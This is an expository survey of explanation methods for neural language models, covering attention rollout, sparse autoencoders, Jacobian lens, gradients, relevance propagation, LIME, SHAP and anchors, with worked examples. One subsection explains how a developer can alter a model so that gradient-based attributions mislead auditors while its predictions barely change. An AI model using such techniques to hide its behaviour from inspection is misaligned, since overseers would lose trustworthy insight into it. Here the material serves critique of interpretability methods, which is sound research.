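A transformer also adds each layer's input to the output of its attention, so part of a token's old representation carries over unchanged. Rollout accounts for this by averaging each layer's weights with the identity matrix, whose rows here are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rows for layer 1 become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and those for layer 2 become (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95). Multiplying the second matrix by the first gives the shares for the first token's final representation:

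- from the first input token: 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59
- from the second input token: 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.41

So the first input token still has the larger share, but its lead is much smaller than 0.9 to 0.1.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that exactly half of each representation carries over. Without the identity matrix, the same calculation gives the first token 0.26 and the second 0.74. In a real model, the proportion depends on the lengths of the vectors, which rollout ignores. Rollout also leaves out everything a transformer layer does besides attention.

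*Attention flow*, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed at the same time, treats the network as a system of pipes and the adjusted weights as their capacities. It computes the most that could flow from each input token to the output. In the example, up to 0.6 can flow from the first input token through the first token's middle representation and 0.05 through the second's, which makes 0.65. The other input token gets 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. (The two figures can add up to more than one because the method computes each flow separately.)

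Rollout and flow agree better than raw attention weights do with both human judgements of importance and gradient-based scores. Agreement with human judgements measures plausibility, and agreement with gradient-based scores is only as reliable as the gradients. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved in 2021 that attention flow can meet the conditions for Shapley values, a method of dividing credit fairly among contributors. But the method divides the flow through the attention weights, and the proof can't show that this flow determines the prediction.

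Lyu and colleagues report that rollout did almost as badly as raw attention in a test of whether scores correctly show that a word raises or lowers the prediction. Any method that only multiplies and adds positive weights has this problem. In "not great", such a method can give "not" a high score but can't show that the word counts against a positive label. Rollout and flow are also purely observational, since they process the recorded weights without changing anything in the model.

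### Learned features

Researchers have since turned from attention back to the representations themselves. Many suspect that networks encode more concepts than they have neurons, which would make single neurons hard to interpret. Under this *superposition hypothesis*, each concept has its own direction in the space of representations, and each neuron contributes to many of these directions.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to find these directions. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on a large number of representations from the model. It approximates each representation h as a sum:

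h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, or *feature*, and each fᵢ ≥ 0 measures how active that feature is. There are usually many more features than neurons. A common training loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ), where ĥ is the approximation. The first term penalizes approximation error, and the second keeps most features inactive for any one input.

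Suppose there are two neurons and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). A representation of (1.4, 1.4) could be the sum of the first two features, each with an activation of 1.4, or the third feature alone with an activation of 2. The second option has the lower penalty because its activations sum to 2 rather than 2.8. An analyst who looked at the neurons one by one would find two moderately active neurons, whereas the autoencoder represents their activity as a single concept.

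The features have no names, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most and guess what they have in common, as Karpathy and his co-authors did with neurons. The approximation also leaves out part of the representation, which the model may still use.

A sparse autoencoder only describes the model's activations, but its features are easy to intervene on. Researchers can remove a feature's term from the sum, or copy its value from another input, which is a form of activation patching. They can also use attribution graphs to trace how features affect one another. These tests are necessary because an active feature may not affect the prediction, as Tiwari and colleagues found with Gemma-2-9B.

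### Translating representations into words

Other methods use the model's own vocabulary to describe a representation. A language model's last step is to multiply its final representation by a matrix to get a score for every token it could produce next. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix to an earlier representation and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works well in late layers, but the list is often meaningless in earlier layers because they encode information differently. The *tuned lens* trains an additional map for each layer to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

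Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, in this case of every number in the final representation with respect to every number in an earlier one. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over positions in the text and over all later positions that each one could affect, which gives one matrix J for each layer. To read a representation h, they compute W·J·h (with a rescaling step before W) and list the tokens with the highest scores. These are words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. A gradient from a single prompt would also reflect how the model is using the concept in that prompt, and the averaging is meant to remove this.

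For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens's lists for the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a calculation with intermediate results 21 and 42 and answer 49, the three numbers reach the top of the list in that order as the layers progress.

The study also tests these readings by changing the representation. Each token corresponds to a direction in the representation, so the researchers can measure how much "spider" and "ant" it contains and swap the two amounts without changing the rest. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, a similar swap produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

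To check whether the lens directions were special, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging over prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of cases, and in only 6 percent when they prevented the lens directions from changing in response. Size alone is therefore not a reliable measure of importance, because most of what a representation contains about a concept can have little effect on the answer.

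The experiments also show that a reading alone can be misleading, because only an intervention revealed whether the model was using the concept in the lens. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, with several kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every task. When the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer accordingly. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model carried on in fluent Spanish even after the swap.

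The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed length, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens until someone asked how long the lines were. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties then changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Accuracy on simple classification hardly fell, and judging whether a text is positive or negative was unaffected. The J-lens may therefore reveal little about why a model calls a film review positive.

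The method has other limits. It lists single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and the list doesn't show how its items are related. Some lists make no sense to people, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. In a broader test of 192 swaps, only 76 produced the expected answer, rising to 101 when the swap was made at double strength. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will depend on the lens directions. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats only a small example on an open model.

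More ambitious methods describe representations in whole sentences. One inserts a representation into a prompt and has the model describe it. Another trains a second model to answer questions about representations. A *natural-language autoencoder* learns to describe a representation in text and reconstruct it from that description. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its intermediate step is text instead of a list of features.

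Gurnee and colleagues note that these methods can express relationships between concepts, which the J-lens can't, but that they take more compute and may produce descriptions with no basis in the representation. A fluent description is easy to believe, and even reconstructing the vector accurately from it would only show that the text preserves what the representation encodes. A stricter test would change one claim in the description, reconstruct the vector from the edited text, put it back into the model and check whether the answer changes to match.

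## Tracing the output back to the input: gradients and relevance propagation

Backpropagation-based methods start at the output and work back through every layer. They therefore credit an input feature for its effect along all the paths that connect it to the prediction, whereas attention weights describe only one step of the computation. The procedure resembles gradient computation in training, and many of these methods need only one backward pass.

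Lyu and colleagues divide the family in two. *Gradient methods* use ordinary gradients of the output with respect to the input. *Propagation methods* change the rules for passing a signal backwards through certain kinds of layer. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, whose input features are pixels, and later applied them to text.

### Responsiveness and contribution

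The simplest importance score for a feature xᵢ is the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ, where F(x) is the model's output, such as the score for "positive". A token has one gradient for every number in its vector, so analysts have to combine them into one score, for example by taking the norm of the gradient vector.

In a linear model, the gradients are the weights. Suppose y = 0.1x₁ + 2x₂ and the input is (50, 1), so the output is 7. The first feature supplies 5 of the 7 and the second only 2, yet the gradients, 0.1 and 2, make the second look twenty times as important. The gradient measures *responsiveness*, or how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly, while the product of weight and value measures *contribution*, or how much of the output the feature accounts for. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of a cat, where gradients show how to make the image more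 like a cat but not what makes it a cat.

*Gradient × input* scores each feature by xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, which gives 5 and 2 in the example. For a token, the score is the dot product of the word vector and its gradients, so it can be negative. In images, a black pixel usually has the value 0, and its score is then 0 even if the classifier recognized a black cat by its colour.

### Flat regions and noise

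Both methods fail where the output has stopped changing with the input, a problem called *saturation*. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. A classifier that already assigns 97 percent probability to a class may be similarly saturated.

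Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients* to solve this problem. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image or a text whose word vectors are all zero, and the scores depend on which baseline the analyst chooses. It collects the gradients along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

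Here α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the points on the line are 2α. The gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying it by the difference between input and baseline, 2 − 0, gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. In the example, five points would give 0.8 and 25 would give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points, but up to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise checking that the scores add up to roughly the difference between the two outputs.

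Integrated gradients also help when evidence is redundant. Suppose a model's output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), where x₁ = 1 represents the presence of "great" and x₂ = 1 the presence of "love". With both words present, the output is 1, both gradients are 0, and deleting either word doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients give each word 0.5.

This method helped reveal a defect in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. The method gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which looked like a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues inspected the network and found that its design did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. Atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond therefore had to contribute equally, so their identical scores were correct.

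On images, integrated gradients often produce speckled maps that are hard to read. The designers of *SmoothGrad* blamed this on gradients that fluctuate rapidly between almost identical inputs. Their method adds random noise to the input N times and averages the resulting scores:

SG(x) = (1/N) Σₖ E(x + gₖ)

E is any of the methods above and each gₖ is a fresh sample of noise. The maps become cleaner, but Lyu and colleagues point out that the original evaluation measured only their readability. If the model is erratic around an input, the speckles accurately reflect that, and smoothing hides them.

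### Custom rules for the backward pass

Many networks contain *ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with 0. An ordinary gradient travels back through such a unit only if the unit's input was positive. *DeconvNet*, an early propagation method, instead lets the backward signal through only if the signal itself is positive. *Guided backpropagation* requires both conditions. These two methods make sharper pictures than ordinary gradients, but they discard negative signals, so they can't reliably show evidence against a prediction, such as "not" in "not great". They also don't solve the saturation problem.

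*Layerwise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a *conservation rule*. The total relevance in each layer must equal the total in the layer above it:

Σᵢ Rᵢ (lower layer) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (upper layer)

The method takes the output as the total and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share in the same way until it reaches the input. A common way to divide it is the ε-rule:

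Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is its weight in neuron j of the next layer, and zⱼ is the weighted sum that neuron j receives. For example, a neuron with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1 has the weighted sum 3 − 2 = 1. If its relevance is also 1, and we ignore the tiny ε, the first input gets 3/1 × 1 = 3 and the second gets −2/1 × 1 = −2, which sum to the neuron's relevance of 1.

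When large terms nearly cancel, their relevance scores can become far larger than the relevance being divided. If the second weight were −1.49, the output would be 0.02, and a relevance of 1 would split into 150 and −149. The small number ε keeps the division stable but absorbs some of the relevance.

Gradient × input also gives 3 and −2 for the first neuron. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP reduces to gradient × input when all activations are piecewise linear, like ReLU. Basic LRP therefore has the same problem with saturation. It still compared well with simple gradients in an early test on text, which deleted the words each method ranked highest. For correctly classified texts, accuracy fell fastest when LRP's ranking determined which words to delete.

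*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced *DeepLIFT*, which deals with saturation by propagating differences from a baseline. The method runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records how much each neuron's value changes. The contributions to a neuron's change must add up to that change. Where a ReLU's input changes by Δz and its output by Δy, the *Rescale rule* multiplies the backward signal by Δy/Δz instead of by the gradient.

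In the saturation example, as x goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input, 1 − x, changes from 1 to −1 and its output changes from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is −1/−2 = 0.5. The other two steps each reverse the sign, so the reversals cancel and x receives a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Integrated gradients give the same score but require a series of gradient calculations.

### Axioms and the question of implementation

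Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated the faults of an explanation method from those of the model, or from the effects of feeding the model altered data. They therefore listed properties that any attribution method should have:

- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. In a second version, a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
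- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. If the probability of "positive" is 0.97 for the film review and 0.33 for the baseline, they sum to 0.64.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- *Symmetry*: two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values get equal scores.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.

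*Path methods* add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing the costs of a project shows that they are the only methods with implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second version of sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that also guarantees symmetry.

Averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, so the result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first feature. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the features could change, gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues think that giving one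 feature all the credit obscures that both matter, and they added a second rule to DeepLIFT that divides the credit equally.

Implementation invariance is the most contested axiom. These two functions are equal for every input:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For the input (3, 1), f and g both output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign 1.5 to the first feature and −0.5 to the second for both functions. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g, so it breaks the axiom. LRP also breaks it.

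Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't mention how the network is built. Two networks that compute the same function should therefore get the same scores, even if their weights differ because training started from different points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that scores could otherwise contain information about the architecture.

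But if a faithful explanation should reflect how the model reached its prediction, it may need to include some of that information. One network subtracts 1 before the inner ReLU and the other after it, so they reach the answer differently. Any method that uses only inputs and outputs satisfies the axiom automatically, but it can't detect this difference. The axiom makes sense for finding out which inputs a function depends on, but it is harder to justify for finding out how a network computes that function. DeepLIFT's two sets of scores don't describe the difference in computation either.

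### Checks with random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations of image classifiers depend on what the model has learned. Hanawa and colleagues' randomization test for similarity measures follows the same idea. Adebayo and colleagues first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency maps after each layer. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95 percent. A network can only do this by memorizing the labels, so a good explanation of it should look different from one for a network trained on the correct labels.

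Simple gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signs became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. Both methods multiply by the input, so even random gradients can produce a picture that resembles it. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily mistake one from a useless network for a real explanation.

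*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why guided backpropagation behaves this way. An image network applies many small filters to each patch of the image. If the filters are random, the ones that respond positively to a patch all point slightly in the direction of that patch. Guided backpropagation adds these filters with positive weights only. Their random parts average out and the patch remains, so the method partly reconstructs the input. Ordinary gradients combine the filters with positive and negative weights, which cancels the patch and leaves noise.

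The proof concerns random networks, but Nie and colleagues found similar behaviour in a trained one. When they changed the class being explained for a picture of a tabby cat, the gradient map changed greatly but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result of a randomization test depends on the task. The study used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for trained models and gave visibly different maps for random ones, so it passed the test. Ordinary gradients passed too. This is compatible with the findings of Nie and colleagues, because a network trained to ignore one object may stop responding to it, and guided backpropagation could then leave that object out of its map without being able to distinguish between classes.

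Methods that leave the gradients unmodified have done better in such tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, on images, randomizing the model's weights changed the scores from every such method tested and from DeepLIFT. This shows only that the scores depend on the model in some way.

### Hiding a model's behaviour from its gradients

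Very similar inputs can also produce very different maps, and a developer can exploit this. In 2020 work cited by Lyu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues manipulated language models so that simple gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad gave misleading scores while the predictions hardly changed.

A small calculation shows how this is possible. For the earlier function 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), integrated gradients give "great" and "love" 0.5 each. Adding the term 0.001 × sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) never changes the output by more than 0.001, but wherever x₁ = x₂, it adds 1 to the gradient for x₁ and subtracts 1 from the gradient for x₂. This happens along the entire straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients now give 1.5 and −0.5, and "love" appears to count against a positive label. The scores still add up to 1, so completeness does not prevent this distortion.

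The gradients correctly describe the altered function's steep ripples, but those ripples are too small to affect any answer, so they don't explain why the review is positive. SmoothGrad would average out the ripples in this example if its noise were much larger than they are, but Wang and colleagues misled it too. The consequences for auditors are the same as with manipulated attention weights.

### Relevance propagation for transformers

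The original LRP rules were not designed for some of the steps in a transformer. Attention multiplies two computed quantities, a weight and a vector. The *softmax* function turns scores into attention weights, and normalization layers rescale each representation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied their rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the layers between them.

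*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for each of these steps. For a product, the rule gives half the relevance to each factor. Suppose an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, which adds 4 to the output. Gradient × input would assign 4 to each factor, counting the contribution twice, while AttnLRP assigns 2 to each. For normalization, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

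The softmax rule gives up strict conservation. If sᵢ is the attention weight that results from the score xᵢ, the rule is:

Rᵢ (score) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ (weight) − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ (weight))

For example, the scores 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.76 to a hidden constant. They argue that part of softmax's output doesn't come from its input, since it produces equal, non-zero weights even when all the scores are zero. Earlier versions either enforced conservation here, which often made the relevance values numerically unstable, or stopped relevance from passing through the softmax.

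To test the method, they replaced the tokens of a text with a neutral value one after another, starting with the most important in one run and the least important in another. If the ranking is good, the model's confidence falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, and the score is the area between the two curves. These are the results for LLaMA 2-7b, a small open language model from 2023:

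| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP that stops at the softmax | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

These figures only partly support Bastings and Filippova's advice to use gradients instead of attention. Rollout did worse than a random order and gradient × input did barely better, but combining attention with gradients worked much better than either. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the low scores of gradient methods to noise in deep networks. They acknowledge a weakness in their test, since replacing tokens may produce text unlike anything the model has seen.

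AttnLRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network, which suggests where to intervene. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the language model Phi-1.5 continued with "Arctic", and a neuron in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold received high relevance. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another one associated with sweets. The model then continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that the neurons can affect the output, but not how much the first one contributed to "Arctic", because the experiment changed both at once.

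The rule for products breaks implementation invariance as well. If a network computes a × b × c by multiplying a and b first, c gets half the relevance and a and b get a quarter each. If it multiplies b and c first, a gets half instead, even though the function is the same.

Later work continues to revise LRP for transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing versions neglect the role of token position, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how LRP disagrees with the effects of removing one token at a time. To address the need to adapt the code to each new architecture, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) passes relevance back along the graph of basic operations that standard software already records to compute gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of AttnLRP to forecasting models and averages the size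 of the relevance over many inputs to turn local scores into a global score for each variable.

### Explaining generated text

All these methods need a single number to explain. A classifier provides one, but a language model writing a paragraph produces a new set of probabilities for every token. Lyu and colleagues list this as one of the family's unsolved problems.

The most direct solution is to explain each generated token separately. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, attributing the probability of each output token to the input tokens. The method attributed "und" mostly to "and", and "Morgen" mostly to "morning". This produces a table with a row for every output token and a column for every input token, which becomes too large to read when the text is hundreds of words long.

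An analyst can also explain the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. This gives each input token a single score, but that score combines the token's influence on the few words that decide the answer with its influence on the many that any answer would contain.

Another difficulty is that each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. If a model works through a calculation before answering, most of the attribution for the final number may go to the line just above it, which the model wrote itself. Gradients can't follow the path further back through that text because choosing a token is a discrete step, so the analyst has to explain the earlier tokens in turn.

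*Contrastive attribution* explains why the model produced one token instead of another by attributing the difference between their scores to the input. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The word "Australia" might contribute 5 to the score for "Sydney" and 2 to that for "Canberra", while "capital" contributes 1 and 3. An explanation of "Sydney" alone would show both words supporting it. The contrast gives "Australia" +3 and "capital" −2, so the model correctly treated "capital" as evidence for Canberra but gave it too little weight. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses this approach to analyse failures of large language models on realistic benchmarks.

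Some researchers use relevance scores to detect or prevent errors rather than to explain predictions. *LRP4RAG* (2024) uses LRP to detect *hallucinations*, or unsupported statements, in systems that retrieve documents before answering. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP scores while a model that handles images and text generates its answer, to try to prevent hallucinations. A score can be useful for this purpose without being faithful, since it only has to differ between sound and hallucinated answers.

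## Changing the input and observing the output

Counterfactual intervention relies on the old idea that A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. Its methods change one part of the input, keep the rest the same and compare the new output with the original. They measure the effect of changing whole words, whereas gradients describe the effect of a tiny change to a vector.

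### Leaving out one word at a time

The simplest method, *leave-one-out*, removes each token in turn and scores it by the change in the output f:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

In the earlier film review example, "great" would score 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37. A text of n tokens takes n + 1 runs of the model.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the method's main weakness with the review "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad". Suppose a classifier outputs 1 (negative) if a review contains "mediocre" or "bad", and 0 otherwise. Removing either word leaves the other, so the output stays at 1 and both words get an importance score of 0.

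Each score of zero is correct, since deleting "bad" alone would not change the label. But a reader will probably conclude, wrongly, that neither word mattered. Finding the mistake requires removing both words at once, so most later methods try removing combinations of words.

### Fitting a simple model to many deletions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced *LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works as follows:

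1. Make several thousand copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present, using at most K words.

The coefficients of the linear model g are the importance scores. The fit minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

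Here z is a copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words it kept, D is the distance from the original text x, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

For the review above, only four combinations matter: both words, "mediocre" alone, "bad" alone, and neither. The outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four count equally, each word gets a coefficient of 0.5. If the copies missing one word count half as much as the original, and the copy missing both counts a tenth as much, each word gets 0.2. The scores approach the zeros of leave-one-out as the neighbourhood shrinks, and the method doesn't determine which width is right.

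Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers for which they knew the words behind each prediction. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limited each model to using at most 10 words from any review, and measured what share of those words LIME found. It found over 90 percent for both kinds of model. A procedure that removed the most influential words one by one did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often has no effect on the prediction.

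This is direct evidence of faithfulness, but only for very simple models. The test also checks only whether LIME identifies the right words, not whether it scores them correctly. And a linear model can't fit every pattern a classifier uses. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of image patches will reveal that. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the copies, which would at least alert users to a poor fit.

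### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME, DeepLIFT, layerwise relevance propagation and three other methods all produce explanations of the form g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ, where φᵢ is the score of feature i. They then proved that only one choice of scores satisfies three conditions:

- *Local accuracy*: φ₀ and the scores of the features present add up to the model's output.
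- *Missingness*: a feature absent from the input scores 0.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score doesn't fall.

The scores are *Shapley values*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payout among players:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The formula is equivalent to adding the words in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when word i is added. Whichever of "mediocre" and "bad" is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each word therefore gets ½, just as integrated gradients gave "great" and "love" half the credit each.

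An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᴹ sets, which is 1,024 for 10 words and over a billion for 30. *SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's name for their version of these values, and they proposed several ways to approximate them. Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression with a different weight for copies that keep k of the M words:

π = (M − 1) / (C(M, k) × k × (M − k))

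C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. With 10 words, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME gives more weight to nearly complete copies. Kernel SHAP gives equal weight to nearly complete and nearly empty copies, and the nearly empty ones show what a word does on its own.

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgements. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. They told another 52 people about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $1 for each correct answer by the highest scorer, or $5 in total. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom when both are present, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. People's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

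The participants knew the model's rules, so they didn't have to guess them. But how to divide credit fairly is partly a convention, and the study mainly shows that people share the convention behind Shapley values. Leave-one-out gives each symptom −3 because removing the cough, for example, would raise the score from 2 to 5. This also describes the model correctly, and a doctor might find it more useful than the Shapley values.

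Nor do Shapley values show how words work together, as a comparison of three simple classifiers makes clear.

| How "mediocre" and "bad" produce an output of 1 | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Both words are necessary | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Each word adds ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Shapley values capture interactions that single deletions miss, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, but averaging hides what kind of interaction it was. A separate score for the pair, f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither), would distinguish the three cases, with values of −1, 1 and 0. Archipelago, a 2020 method, measures interactions between pairs similarly, by erasing all the other features. According to Lyu and colleagues, only synthetic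 tasks support its faithfulness. There are also many pairs to score, with 4,950 in a text of just 100 words.

The uniqueness proof also assumes that f(S) is well defined, but a model has no standard way to process a review with missing words. Lyu and colleagues find no empirical evidence that SHAP's approximations are as faithful as exact Shapley values.

### Finding a sufficient set of words

Other methods return a set of words instead of scores. Some look for the smallest set whose removal changes the label, which for our review would be "mediocre" and "bad" together. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for a set that is enough to keep the label the same. It responds to a problem with LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive score, and a reader might then expect "not" to count as praise in other reviews.

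An *anchor* is a set of words A that meets the condition

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z contains A) ≥ τ

In words, at least a share τ of random variations of the text that keep A must receive the same label. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and make the variations by replacing the other words with words of the same part of speech, preferring similar ones. If several sets qualify, they prefer the one with the highest *coverage*, the share of all random variations that contain it.

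The search starts with an empty set and adds one word at a time. At each step, it estimates the precision of every candidate from a few runs, then does more runs for those that could still be the best. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad" together. For "mediocre, maybe even bad", either "mediocre" or "bad" alone is an anchor, so a user who sees only one of them won't learn that the other is also enough.

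Anchors can expose strange behaviour. When asked which animal a photograph showed, one system correctly answered "dog". The anchor for that answer was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture.

In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's outputs on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who saw LIME's explanations. Precision is the share of correct answers among the cases where people felt able to predict. An anchor doesn't apply to texts that lack its words, so it can have high precision while covering few inputs. The study is good evidence that people understand anchors, but it doesn't show how the model processes the words in them.

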